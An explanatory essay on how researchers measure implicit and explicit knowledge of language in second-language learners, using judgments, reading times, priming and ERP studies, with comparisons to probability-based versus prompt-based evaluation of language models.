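# Implicit and explicit knowledge of language in people, and what it suggests about language models and human raters

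## What is implicit knowledge of language, and how is it measured?

Implicit knowledge of language is knowledge that a person uses to understand or produce sentences but cannot state. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person is aware of and can use deliberately or put into words. Most native speakers of English say "a big red car" and never "a red big car", yet few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. Conversely, a student can memorize a table of German case endings and still stumble over them in conversation. A person can seem to have one kind of knowledge about a sentence without the other, and researchers have described a similar-looking gap in language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting the next word.

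An English speaker in her second year of Spanish might read *el casa*, where Spanish requires *la casa* ("the house"), and say the sentence is fine. The rule is new to her because English nouns have no gender. Yet electrodes on her scalp still record a different response to the faulty phrase than to the correct one. Tokowicz and MacWhinney (2005) reported this pattern in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Sensitivity to Violations in Second Language Grammar* for a group of 20 such students, whose judgments were near chance. The example of a single student is a simplification, because brain responses of this kind are averaged over many sentences and usually many people.

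*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of measuring what a language model knows about language. The first looks directly at the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" should be more probable than "is" because the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes just before the verb. The second puts the same words inside a question that asks the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that did this task perfectly would give "is" and "are" the same probabilities as before. This isn't guaranteed, and in Hu and Levy's experiments the two methods often disagreed.

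Companies that develop language models pay raters, people who judge text, to say which of two answers is better or whether an answer contains a fault, and use their verdicts to train and test models. If a rater can register a fault without reporting it, her reading times might contain information that her verdict leaves out. Questioning a model carries a similar risk. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about a sentence does not prove that it lacks the grammatical pattern. But the similarity between people and models may be shallow. A voltage on the scalp and a number from a network's output layer are very different things, and a person can give a wrong verdict because she guessed or misread the instructions.

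### Two kinds of knowledge

*Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language* (Ellis, 2005) lists the differences that language-learning researchers usually draw between the two kinds of knowledge. Implicit knowledge is procedural, meaning knowledge of how to do something, and speakers use it automatically in fluent speech. Explicit knowledge is declarative, like knowing the date of a battle, and speakers access it with effort, typically when they have time to plan or run into difficulty. Speakers can in principle put explicit knowledge into words, but they can do so with implicit knowledge only by first forming an explicit version of it.

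A learner can be conscious of a rule but lack the vocabulary to explain it, so a test that requires learners to state the rule will underestimate their explicit knowledge. Ellis describes a study in which Green and Hecht gave faulty English sentences to 300 German students. The students corrected 78% of the sentences but stated the right rule in only 46% of cases. Green and Hecht suggested that the students' explicit rules covered only part of what they knew implicitly. Ellis doubts the method because students with unlimited time to correct a sentence can consult any rule they know.

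Awareness does not cleanly separate implicit from explicit knowledge. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, whose work Ellis draws on, distinguished recognizing instantly that a sentence is wrong from knowing why it is wrong. A child who can do only the first is aware of her intuition but not of the rule behind it. A stated judgment about a sentence can therefore rest on implicit knowledge, explicit knowledge or both, and the judgment alone is not enough to tell which.

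Confidence does not distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge either. Ellis found that learners' certainty and their reported use of a rule were significantly correlated for 55 of his 68 test sentences, contrary to his expectation that they would be less certain when they applied a rule than when they went by feel.

### Competence, performance and acceptability

In linguistics, Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) had already drawn a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, how the speaker actually uses it. Performance depends on competence, but also on memory, attention and slips, so recordings of ordinary talk are full of false starts and violations of rules the speaker knows. Competence is a system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence, and speakers cannot become conscious of most of it. The linguist tries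 to describe "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge".

Competence and implicit knowledge are closely related but not the same. Chomsky used "competence" for the knowledge of an ideal speaker in a perfectly uniform community. Psychologists use "implicit knowledge" to describe actual people, including learners whose internal rules are wrong. Still, Ellis points out that Chomsky's followers and their connectionist opponents, who explain language learning by general pattern-learning, agree that linguistic competence consists of implicit knowledge.

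Chomsky's distinction corresponds to one between grammaticality and acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language generate it, and acceptable if a speaker finds it natural and understands it at once. Both are matters of degree, and a sentence can rank high on one and low on the other. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". The rules of English allow it, but the reader has to remember "called" for eleven words before reaching "up", and speakers would rather say "I called up the man". People also often accept "the key to the cabinets are missing", even though it breaks the agreement rule.

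Speakers cannot inspect their own grammar, so they judge whether a sentence is acceptable, and the linguist infers from this whether it is grammatical. For this reason *Acceptability judgments and linguistic competence*, a review of the debate, prefers the term "acceptability judgment" to "grammaticality judgment", the usual name in second-language research. The same caution applies to measures that don't rely on judgments, such as reading times and brain responses. These are performance too, and lapses of memory and attention also affect them, so no instrument measures competence alone.

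### Stated judgments

In the simplest test, experimenters ask people whether a sentence is good. They mix grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, often in minimal pairs (two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical), and score the answers.

Ellis asked 91 learners of English and 20 native speakers to judge whether 68 written sentences were grammatical, in a timed and an untimed test. The sentences covered 17 points of grammar, and half contained an error, such as "Martin complete his assignment yesterday". In the timed test, the limit for each sentence was 20% longer than native speakers' average response time in a pilot study, and ranged from 1.8 to 6.24 seconds. The limit was meant to give participants little chance to retrieve a rule, so that they had to rely on implicit knowledge. In the untimed test, they took as long as they liked, rated their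 certainty, and said whether they had used a rule or gone by feel.

Learners scored 54% with the time limit and 82% without it, but the 28-point difference can't all be attributed to explicit knowledge. Ellis counted unanswered items as wrong, which lowers any timed score. The learners also took the untimed test second, when they had already seen the material. And native speakers, who presumably did not need textbook rules, also scored lower with the time limit, at 80% compared with 96% without it.

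Experimenters can instead ask for a rating, say from 1 to 5. Ratings record differences that yes-or-no answers miss, and many sentences reliably land in the middle of the scale. Linguists disagree about why. Some think the grammar itself is graded, while others think a sentence is either in the language or not, and that processing difficulty produces the middling ratings. The ratings cannot settle this, because people give graded ratings even for categories with clear boundaries. *Acceptability judgments and linguistic competence* notes that they do so when judging whether numbers are odd or even. The same review lists influences on judgments that have little to do with grammar, including the judge's mental state, her training in linguistics, how often she has met the construction before, the context, and the clarity of the instructions.

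### Reading times, word monitoring and priming

An indirect measure is a response that reveals a person's sensitivity to a sentence's form when the person hasn't been asked about that form. Several indirect measures are reaction times.

In self-paced reading, a person sees a sentence one word or short phrase at a time and presses a button to bring up the next. The computer records the time between presses. If readers are slower on "home" in "Yesterday he walk home" than in "Yesterday he walked home", the missing ending has affected them. The delay often appears a word or two after the error, so experimenters keep the words that follow it identical in both versions.

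In eye-tracking studies, the whole sentence stays on the screen while a camera records where the reader looks. For each word, researchers measure how long the reader looked at it on the first pass, the total time including return visits, and how often the reader jumped back to earlier text. First-pass times are more promising measures of implicit knowledge because they leave less room for deliberate checking than return visits do.

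In a word-monitoring task, people listen to sentences and press a button when they hear a target word they were given in advance. In the critical sentences, the target comes straight after an error. Researchers treat a slower press than in the correct version as a sign of sensitivity to the error. Listeners usually also answer a question about the content, which keeps their attention on meaning.

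All three methods share a weakness. A delay means that something made the sentence harder to process, but grammar is only one of several possible causes. *Acceptability judgments and linguistic competence* describes experiments in which the linguist Philip Hofmeister compared questions that began with "who" and with "which employee". People read faster with the more informative phrase, at the point where they had to recover it from memory. Earlier accounts had explained this difference through linguistic categories, but Hofmeister attributed it to memory. To attribute a slowdown to an error, an experimenter therefore needs a control sentence that matches in every other respect.

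Structural priming can measure implicit knowledge without relying on errors. It is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, or to process it more easily in comprehension. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* summarizes Kathryn Bock's first demonstration of the effect, in an experiment disguised as a memory test. After hearing a passive sentence, speakers more often described an unrelated picture with a passive, such as "The church is being struck by lightning". In production, the size of the effect is the proportion of descriptions that use a structure after people hear it, minus the proportion that use it after they hear the alternative.

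A speaker who reuses a sentence structure with new words must have some representation of that structure, whether or not she could describe it. But memory for particular verbs also adds to the tendency to reuse a structure. People who have just completed "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic…" are more likely to finish "The patient showed…" with the same structure than people whose first sentence had "gave". Experimenters interested in abstract structure therefore change the verb between sentences.

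Branigan and Pickering (2017), in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, observe that most cognitive scientists expect linguists to base their theories on explicit judgments of acceptability. They would prefer to use priming instead. Critics have replied that priming effects are too weak to decide many fine points of syntax. Priming is also limited because it tests whether a person represents a structure, not whether she noticed a particular mistake.

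### Event-related potentials

Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's constant electrical activity, but the reaction to any one word is far too small to see in the recording. Experimenters therefore mark exactly when each critical word appears, cut out the stretch of signal that follows, and average many such stretches. Activity unrelated to the word tends to cancel out, leaving a curve of voltage over time called an event-related potential (ERP).

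Researchers name the recurring waves in this curve after their polarity and approximate timing in milliseconds. Two of these waves matter for language. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 ms after a word that fits poorly in its context. *Second-language learning and changes in the brain* (Osterhout, Poliakov and colleagues, 2008) gives the example "The cat will bake the food", where "bake" is grammatical but absurd. The P600 is a positive wave that follows a grammatical error, as in "The cat will eating the food". It begins around 500 ms after the wrong word and lasts at least half a second. Researchers commonly measure either wave as the average voltage within a fixed window. *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer and Crocker, 2017) mentions 350 to 550 ms for the N400 and 600 to 900 ms for the P600. The effect is the difference in this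 average between faulty words and matched correct ones.

In a typical session, Osterhout and colleagues showed learners of French 30 faulty and 30 correct sentences of each type. Each word stayed on the screen for 350 ms, with a 300 ms gap before the next. A second and a half after the last word, the learner had to judge the sentence. This lets researchers compare brain responses and stated judgments on the same sentences. But because the learners knew they would have to judge each sentence, they had a reason to look for errors.

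Researchers also don't agree on what a P600 means. In 1994, Lee Osterhout asked whether it reflects the analysis of the sentence, a reaction to the anomaly, or an attempt to repair it. A difference between two averaged waves shows that the brain responded differently to two sets of sentences, but it doesn't by itself show that the person knew a rule or reacted to any particular error in the set.

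### Sensitivity on a common scale

Percentages correct mix up two things: how well a person can tell good sentences from bad, and how willing she is to call something wrong. Signal detection theory, which began with the problem of spotting blips on a radar screen, separates them. Call it a hit when she rejects an ungrammatical sentence and a false alarm when she rejects a grammatical one. Sensitivity is then

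d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Suppose Anna rejects 80% of the bad sentences and 20% of the good ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Ben, who is more reluctant to reject sentences, rejects 50% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones, so his d′ is 0 − (−1.75) = 1.75. Anna judges 80% of the sentences correctly and Ben 73%, but Ben separates the two kinds at least as well. Anyone who rejects both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero. The formula assumes that good and bad sentences produce impressions with the same bell-shaped spread. It can't be used with rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers have to adjust those first.

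After one month, the better half of the learners in Osterhout and colleagues' French study had a d′ of 2.0 for sentences with a nonsensical word and 0.5 for sentences with a plural error that is silent in spoken French.

The formula also works for indirect measures. An experimenter can choose a cutoff, treat every reading time above it as an "error" response, and count hits and false alarms as before. The usual evidence for a dissociation, in which one measure shows an effect and another measure of the same knowledge does not, compares quantities in different units, such as a statistically significant voltage difference and a score near 50%. An indirect task advantage is a stronger finding because it requires the indirect measure to have the higher sensitivity when both are on the same scale.

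### The probability of a sentence

A language model's basic operation is to assign a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. As Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains, training consists of predicting the next word in a huge body of text, comparing the prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusting the model's internal parameters to shrink the error. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

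P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities, because multiplying them gives tiny numbers.

Language models assign tiny probabilities even to good sentences. Each additional word multiplies the total by a number below one, and rare words lower it further, so a long, flawless sentence about photosynthesis can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Minimal pairs avoid most of this problem by comparing two nearly identical sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is", the probabilities of the words before the verb are identical and cancel out. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.3 and "is" 0.1, and gives "on the table" the same probability after both, the correct sentence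 is three times as probable. This ranks the two sentences but doesn't provide a threshold above which a sentence counts as good.

To get a model's stated judgment, Hu and Levy used prompts such as one asking whether "Every child has studied" is a good sentence of English, yes or no. They scored the reply by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Both of their methods therefore used the output layer, but one measured the probability of the sentence itself and the other measured the probability of an answer about the sentence. Millière notes that to answer, a model must also have learned what grammaticality means and be able to put its own sensitivity to syntax into words. Requirements beyond the knowledge that a test is meant to measure are called task demands, and people face them too.

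Hu and Levy suggest that if Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences are the natural evidence of its competence, and its responses to prompts are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for models. He argues that a tired or distracted person can recover from an error given more time, while a model computes the same distribution every time, so its failures are failures of competence.

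### Two meanings of "direct"

The word "direct" has opposite meanings in psychology and in research on language models. Psychologists call a test direct if the experimenter asks for the knowledge, so an acceptability judgment is direct and a reading time is indirect. *Measuring implicit and explicit knowledge in second language research* (Rebuschat, 2013) reviews this distinction. Hu and Levy call a method direct if the researcher reads the probabilities from the model's output layer, and they contrast it with asking the model.

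Plainer names avoid the problem. "Stated judgment" can refer to the verdict a person or a model gives when asked a question. "Indirect measure" can still refer to human reading times, priming effects and brain responses, and "probability readout" to what Hu and Levy take from the output layer. Using separate names for the human and model measures also avoids assuming that a probability readout is a model's equivalent of a P600.

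## Do brain responses detect errors that learners' judgments miss?

Brain responses sometimes detect errors that learners' judgments miss. In the first weeks of a course, adults' brains can respond differently to correct and faulty forms while their judgments of those forms are no better than guesses. But other learners judge sentences fairly well and show no measurable brain response to the errors, and in several experiments the two measures improve together. The clearest case of brain responses distinguishing correct from faulty forms before judgments did comes from single French words, so it concerns vocabulary rather than grammar.

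### French words after 14 hours of teaching

McLaughlin, Osterhout and Kim (2004), in *Neural correlates of second-language word learning*, followed 18 university students taking introductory French and compared them with eight people who had never studied it. They tested the students three times during the nine-month course, after an average of 14, 63 and 138 hours of teaching.

In each session, participants saw 112 pairs of letter strings. The first string was always a French word. The second was a related word (*chien–chat*, "dog–cat"), an unrelated word (*maison–soif*, "house–thirst") or a pseudoword, a string that looks like a French word but isn't one. The experimenters made pseudowords such as *nasier* by replacing one or two middle letters in words from the students' textbook. Participants had to say whether the second string was a real word. Native speakers show the largest N400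 after pseudowords, a smaller one after unrelated words and the smallest after related words, so the experimenters looked for this pattern.

In the first session, the students' judgments did not distinguish real words from pseudowords. They accepted about 62% of the real words and 63% of the pseudowords, which gives a d′ of 0.0. The eight nonlearners, who had never studied French, scored about the same, at −0.1. Yet the students' N400 was larger after pseudowords than after either kind of real word, while the nonlearners' N400 showed no difference in any session.

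| Mean hours of teaching | Students tested | Related / unrelated words accepted | Pseudowords accepted | d′ | Larger N400 after pseudowords? | Smaller N400 after related than unrelated words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | 61% / 62% | 63% | 0.0 | Yes | No |
| 63 | 16 | 70% / 65% | 48% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 138 | 13 | 74% / 71% | 44% | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The students' N400 responses differed between words and pseudowords before they differed between related and unrelated words, which suggests that the students learned what the words looked like before they learned what they meant. Their judgments improved more slowly. After 138 hours, the students still accepted 44% of the pseudowords as words.

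The students had received 5 to 28 hours of teaching before the first session, and the difference in N400 between words and pseudowords was larger in students with more hours (r = 0.72). On the line that McLaughlin and colleagues fitted, the difference is just under 1 microvolt at 5 hours and nearly 4 at 28. The difference also grew with how often the test words had occurred in the reading assigned so far (r = 0.67). These correlations suggest that the N400 result is unlikely to be noise. Hours of teaching did not predict d′ (r = 0.09), but this adds less to the argument than it seems to, because the d′ scores clustered around zero and left little variation for teaching to explain.

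After 14 hours, the students may simply have learned to react to familiar strings of letters. McLaughlin and colleagues checked this by counting letter combinations in the first four chapters of the textbook. Sequences of two or three letters were about equally common in the words and the pseudowords, but sequences of four letters were rarer in the pseudowords. The researchers still attributed the effect to whole words, because the frequency of the four-letter sequences correlated almost perfectly with the frequency of the words (r = 0.99). But because the two frequencies are so closely correlated, the data are consistent with either explanation. Even a reaction to a whole word may show only that the students had some memory of seeing it, not that they knew it was French.

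The samples were small, and five of the 18 students left the course before the end. If the weaker ones left, the averages in the table exaggerate how much a typical student's judgments improved. Their leaving doesn't affect the main finding, which comes from the first session, when all 18 were still in the course.

### Opposite results for gender and number in Spanish

To test grammar, Tokowicz and MacWhinney recruited 34 English speakers in their first four semesters of Spanish and analyzed data from 20 of them. The students judged each sentence after reading it.

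The errors involved three constructions, which differ in how closely Spanish resembles English. Verb tense works similarly in the two languages. Determiners, words such as "the" and "a", mark number differently. English uses "the" before both "house" and "houses", while Spanish changes *la* to *las*. Spanish determiners also mark gender, which is new to an English speaker.

Gender errors produced the clearest P600, although the students judged only 57.88% of the gender sentences correctly. They judged 70.38% of the number sentences correctly, but number errors produced no P600. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 for gender and 1.1 for number. In the same 20 people, therefore, the brain responses suggested more sensitivity to gender errors than the judgments did, and less sensitivity to number errors.

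The study's abstract reports that accuracy was near chance for all constructions. That is a fair description of the gender judgments, but a score of 70.38% is well above 50%. Readers who know only the abstract will conclude that brain responses detected errors that judgments missed, and they won't learn of the opposite result.

Interference from English could explain the missing P600. On this account, learners carry over their processing habits, which cause trouble where the new language has a similar feature that works differently. English speakers are used to a "the" that never changes, so they overlook the number on a Spanish determiner as they read. They have no habits for gender, so English doesn't interfere. This doesn't explain why their judgments were better for number than for gender. Perhaps number is easier to check when there is time, since a student who sees a noun ending in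 *-s* can look back for *los* or *las*, whereas she often has to know the noun's gender already.

In a pilot study, Tokowicz and MacWhinney found that learners judged sentences better when they received feedback. We cannot tell from the improvement alone why feedback helped. It may have taught learners something about Spanish, shown them what the experimenter wanted, or given them the confidence to act on a vague sense that a sentence was off. If either of the last two happened, their earlier answers understated what they knew, and the low scores were partly a result of the task.

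### Dutch learners who know the gender but show no P600

Long experience with a language doesn't guarantee a brain response to errors. Meulman, Stowe and colleagues (2014), in *An ERP study on L2 syntax processing*, tested 19 speakers of French, Italian, Spanish or Romanian who had moved to the Netherlands at 16 or later and had lived there for 16 years on average. Dutch nouns take either *de* or *het* for "the", and the choice is mostly unpredictable. Some of the test sentences had the wrong one, such as *het tuin* for *de tuin* ("the garden"). Participants read half the sentences and heard the other half, and judged each one.

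The learners judged 62.8% of the gender sentences correctly, compared with 92.2% for native speakers. When the learners saw the nouns alone and had unlimited time to click on *de* or *het*, they chose the right article for 87.3% of them. The native speakers showed a clear P600 to the gender errors, but the learners showed none in either reading or listening, and those who knew the gender of more nouns did not show a larger response. The learners did show a P600 when a verb had the wrong form, as in "she has invite" for "she has invited", and they judged 79.5% of those sentences correctly.

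A small P600 could have disappeared in the averaging. Suppose a learner recognizes the answer for a quarter of the sentences and guesses the rest. She will get 62.5% right, almost exactly the score of the Dutch learners. If she produces a P600 only when she recognizes an error, her average will show a wave a quarter of the normal size, which could easily go undetected in an experiment with 19 people. Still, these learners knew the gender of most of the nouns. Meulman and colleagues conclude that the learners had this knowledge but did not use it as the sentence unfolded, and that they judged the sentences by some slower route.

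The Spanish students scored lower on gender, at 57.88%, but showed a robust P600, so accuracy alone can't predict whether a group will show one. One reason may be that the ending of a Spanish noun often indicates its gender, so a beginner could notice that *el* rarely comes before a word like *casa*. Dutch has few such clues. Still, some late learners of Dutch do show a P600 for gender errors. In an earlier study by Loerts that Meulman and colleagues discuss, the most proficient Polish immigrants showed one when they heard similar sentences. Meulman and colleagues included spoken sentences to test whether listening explained this result, but it did not help their own learners with gender.

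### Brain responses that follow the judgments

In other experiments, the people who judge sentences well also show a P600, and those who judge poorly don't. In *Implicit and Explicit Second Language Training Recruit Common Neural Mechanisms for Syntactic Processing*, Batterink and Neville (2013) taught adults new grammatical rules in about an hour. They explained the rules to one group and exposed the other to examples. In both groups, learners who could tell good sentences from bad ones showed a P600 to errors, while those who couldn't showed no significant P600. Learners with better judgments also had larger responses. The successful learners could put the rules into words, even if nobody had explained them, so the P600 accompanied explicit knowledge in this experiment.

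This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the P600 is generally an early sign of knowledge that hasn't reached awareness. If it were, at least some of the unsuccessful learners should have shown it. Some may have, but the group may have been too small or too varied to produce a significant average. It's also possible that an hour of training gave them no knowledge for a brain response to reveal.

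White, Genesee and Steinhauer (2012), in *Brain Responses before and after Intensive Second Language Learning*, tested Korean and Chinese speakers at the start and end of a nine-week English course. Errors in the regular past tense produced a P600 only at the end. It was larger in learners who judged the sentences more accurately, and for sentences that the learner went on to judge correctly.

To show that a learner's brain responded to an error she missed, an experimenter should look at the sentences she misjudged. Many experiments instead average the responses to all of the sentences. Meulman and colleagues did this because dropping the misjudged sentences leaves fewer to average, which makes the wave noisier. But if a group accepts half of the errors, its P600 could come entirely from the half it rejected. The average would then look like evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the brain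 responses and the judgments agreed on every sentence.

A P600 can reflect a pattern that the learner applies to new material, not just the kind of familiarity that could explain the French result. Deng, Deng and Feng (2022), in *An Event-Related Potentials Study on the Syntactic Transfer Effect*, tested 26 Chinese learners of English, some of whom had received training, on a type of agreement that the training had not included. Only the trained group showed a P600 to errors.

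### N400 responders and P600 responders

A group average can also hide differences between people. In *Individual differences reveal stages of L2 grammatical acquisition* (2012), Tanner, McLaughlin and colleagues recorded ERPs to subject–verb agreement errors, such as *ich wohnt* ("I lives") for *ich wohne*, in native German speakers and in English speakers taking first-year or third-year German. Native speakers and third-year students showed large P600s. The average for first-year students showed an N400 followed by a P600, as if each student had produced both.

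Tanner and colleagues looked at individual students and found that most had either an N400 or a P600, not both. The two-part wave came from averaging these two groups together, and few students in either group showed it. The type of response was related to how well a student judged the sentences. According to a summary in *An Event Related Field Study of Rapid Grammatical Plasticity*, students with larger P600s had higher d′ scores.

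One interpretation is that beginners store "ich wohne" as a familiar combination and react to "ich wohnt" much as they would to an odd word, and that the response changes to a P600 once they learn the agreement rule. McLaughlin, Tanner and colleagues (2010) argued for stages of this kind in *Brain Potentials Reveal Discrete Stages of L2 Grammatical Learning*, in part because the same sentences can produce different responses in the same learner as a course goes on. Mickan and Lemhöfer (2020) reported a similar pattern among Germans learning Dutch in *Tracking Syntactic Conflict between Languages over the Course of L2 Acquisition*. The beginners responded to word-order errors with a wave resembling an N400, where the experimenters expected a P600.

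Proficient speakers can also show an N400. Tanner, Inoue and Osterhout (2013), in *Brain-based individual differences in online L2 grammatical comprehension*, found that proficient Spanish–English bilinguals varied along a continuum, from people with mostly an N400 to people with mostly a P600. *Robust neurocognitive individual differences in grammatical agreement processing* describes systematic differences in the size and type of response even among native speakers, in a sample of 114 highly literate people who spoke only English. Hao et al. (2025) studied heritage speakers of Spanish, who learned it at home as children but live where another language dominates. More proficient speakers had larger P600s to gender errors, while those who used Spanish more had larger N400s to some of the errors. Hao and colleagues suggest that these speakers were matching patterns of sound and word endings.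 If so, an N400 can reflect a lasting way of processing a language as well as a stage on the way to a P600.

Because of these differences, a missing P600 in a group average is weak evidence that learners did not notice an error, unless researchers also check individual responses. If some learners have a negative wave and others a positive one at the same moment, the two can cancel out and leave a flat average, even though everyone responded to the error. Meulman and colleagues checked for this in their learners of Dutch and found that almost no one had either response to gender errors.

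### The same scores with different brain responses

Brain responses can also differ between learners who judge equally well. Morgan-Short, Steinhauer and colleagues (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Second Language Training*, taught adults an artificial language called Brocanto2. It has 13 words and describes moves in a computer game similar to chess. For example, *Blom neimo lu neep li praz* means that the square blom-piece switches places with the neep-piece. Using an artificial language let the experimenters control everything the learners heard, and Brocanto2 was small enough to master within days.

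All the learners trained for 13.5 minutes at the start and again in a later session. The 16 people in the explicit group heard explanations of the grammar with 33 examples. The 14 people in the implicit group heard the same examples and 94 more, without explanation. Both groups then practiced by carrying out moves they heard described and by describing moves they saw.

The experimenters recorded ERPs twice. The early test came as soon as a learner's comprehension in practice rose above chance, after about 50 minutes on average. The late test came at the end, when both groups carried out around 95% of the moves correctly. In each test, learners judged correct sentences and sentences with a word of the wrong type, such as the verb *nim* ("capture") where an adjective belonged.

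The groups' d′ scores did not differ significantly in either test, and both were above 2.5 by the end. The brain responses did differ:

| | Explicit group | Implicit group |
|---|---|---|
| Early test | No significant effect | N400 |
| Late test | Positive wave at the front of the scalp, then P600 | Negative wave at the front of the scalp, then P600, with a further negative wave at the front |

Native speakers often show a negative wave at the front of the scalp followed by a P600 when they hear a word-order error. Only the implicit group developed this pattern. Morgan-Short and colleagues conclude that adults can learn to process a new language much as native speakers do, but that the kind of training matters.

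The finding that the two groups performed the same calls for some caution, because a study with 30 learners could easily miss a moderate difference in d′. The implicit group also improved significantly more between the tests than the explicit group.

Even so, on the early test the explicit group showed no significant brain response to the errors, although its judgments did not differ significantly from those of a group that did show one. The explicit group's practice scores show that it had learned something from the explanations, which someone who had only the ERPs might have missed.

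Morgan-Short, Finger and colleagues (2012), in *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses*, retested learners of the language after months without exposure to it. Their proficiency had not changed, but their brain responses had become more like those of native speakers. The implicit group now showed a negative wave at the left front of the scalp between 300 and 500 ms, while the explicit group showed a negative wave only later in the response. If the result is reliable, the way people process a language can change without further study, even when their scores do not.

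Learners can also score well while doing the task in an unusual way. *ERP evidence for different strategies in the processing of case markers* reports that learners of a miniature version of Japanese judged its sentences very accurately, but their brain responses differed in part from those of native speakers. The participants had plenty of time to answer, which may have pushed the scores so high that no difference could show. Or the learners may have used a different strategy that worked just as well in such a small language.

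Batterink and Neville found a P600 after both kinds of training, and both Brocanto2 groups also had one by the end, so the studies disagree mainly about the waves that accompany it. Those waves also seem to depend on what the learner has to master. *Second Language Acquisition of Gender Agreement in Explicit and Implicit Training Conditions* (Morgan-Short, Sanz and colleagues, 2010) found that the effects of training on brain responses to gender errors varied with the structure and the learner's proficiency. A 2014 review, *Electrophysiological Approaches to Understanding Second Language Acquisition*, concludes that implicit training may produce a fuller native-like response, at least for syntax.

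In *Neurolinguistics and second language teaching*, Rastelli questions how researchers in such experiments measure proficiency, compare groups and separate implicit from explicit teaching. He argues that definitions that avoid circularity would make the results easier to replicate. The labels "implicit" and "explicit" describe the teaching better than the learners' knowledge. Nobody explained the rules to the implicit group in Brocanto2, but its members received feedback on hundreds of practice sentences and could have worked out rules themselves, as Batterink and Neville's successful learners did.

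### Which measure comes first

Brain responses gave clearer evidence of learning than judgments did for French pseudowords and Spanish gender. Judgments gave clearer evidence for Spanish number and Dutch gender, and the two measures largely agreed in the German and English courses. Learners of Dutch judged gender well without consistently showing an ERP effect, which should rarely happen if ERPs were simply a more sensitive test of the knowledge behind judgments. A significant voltage difference alongside a d′ of zero does not prove that ERPs are more sensitive either, because the two measures have not been put on the same scale.

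What the learner has to do may explain part of the pattern. A student who has met a French word a few times may react to it differently from a string she has never seen, well before she trusts that reaction enough to base an answer on it. An immigrant who has learned the gender of a Dutch noun can retrieve it when asked, but not fast enough to use it as the word goes by. This account explains the Spanish results less well. Gender and number are both regular in Spanish, yet the same students, reading at the same speed, showed a P600 to only one of them.

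## Do reading times and priming show the same pattern?

Reading times often show the opposite pattern from the brain responses to French words and Spanish gender. Adults who know a rule of English on a written test can read a violation of it without slowing down, much as the immigrants in the Netherlands knew which article a noun takes but showed no P600 to the wrong one. Priming seldom conflicts with judgments, because people mostly reuse structures they would call acceptable.

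### Readers who know the plural rule but don't slow down

Jiang (2012), in *Automaticity in a Second Language*, reviews two of his own studies of Chinese speakers of English, published in 2004 and 2007. He wanted to know which rules learners apply automatically, without conscious attention. The learners got everything right on a pencil-and-paper test of the plural. They then read sentences word by word on a screen and answered questions about the content. Some sentences contained an error, such as "John saw one of his friend in the room". Native speakers read the faulty sentences reliably more slowly than the correct ones, but the Chinese speakers did not.

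Jiang concludes that the learners had no automatic command of the plural. In his view, self-paced reading leaves little room for explicit knowledge, because readers are trying to understand the sentence, don't have to produce anything, and can't go back and check, since each word disappears when the next one appears. The results support him on this point, because these learners knew the rule explicitly and should have slowed down if they had been applying it as they read.

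*Investigation of the Relationship Between Animacy and L2 Learners' Acquisition of the English Plural Morpheme* (Tamura, 2022) describes a comparison in the 2004 study that used only correct sentences. Participants read sentences like "The key to the cabinet was rusty" and "The key to the cabinets was rusty". Both take "was" because the subject is "key". Native speakers were slower with "cabinets", since a plural noun just before "was" interferes with the singular verb. The same interference leads people to accept the incorrect "the key to the cabinets are missing". The learners did not slow down. Jiang's explanation is that they had not registered the *-s* on "cabinets".

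### A missing rule or a slow one

Coughlin and Tremblay (2011), in *Native and Non-Native Processing of Short and Long Agreement Dependencies in French*, object to the 2004 study because a learner might know the plural rule just as a native speaker does and still fail to apply it in time. In one of that study's sentences, "The bridge to the island were about 10 miles away", three words separate "bridge" from "were". The reader has to remember that "bridge" is singular until she reaches the verb, which is harder in a second language.

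If distance is the problem, learners should do better when the two words are next to each other, and Coughlin and Tremblay describe several experiments in which they did. Sagarra and Herschensohn found that English speakers with an intermediate level of Spanish slowed down at errors in phrases like *el prototipo famosa*, where the adjective should be *famoso*. Keating tracked the eye movements of English speakers at several levels of Spanish and found that only the advanced learners reacted to gender errors, and only when the noun and adjective were adjacent. But Foote found that advanced learners reacted even when other words came between the two, so distance does not always prevent learners from noticing an error.

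Limits on memory and attention can also make people's stated judgments less accurate. Coughlin and Tremblay report an experiment in which McDonald asked native speakers of English to judge sentences while they held other material in memory or listened through noise. Their judgments resembled those of learners working under normal conditions. The native speakers still knew the grammar, so learners' failures could also come from limits on memory and attention.

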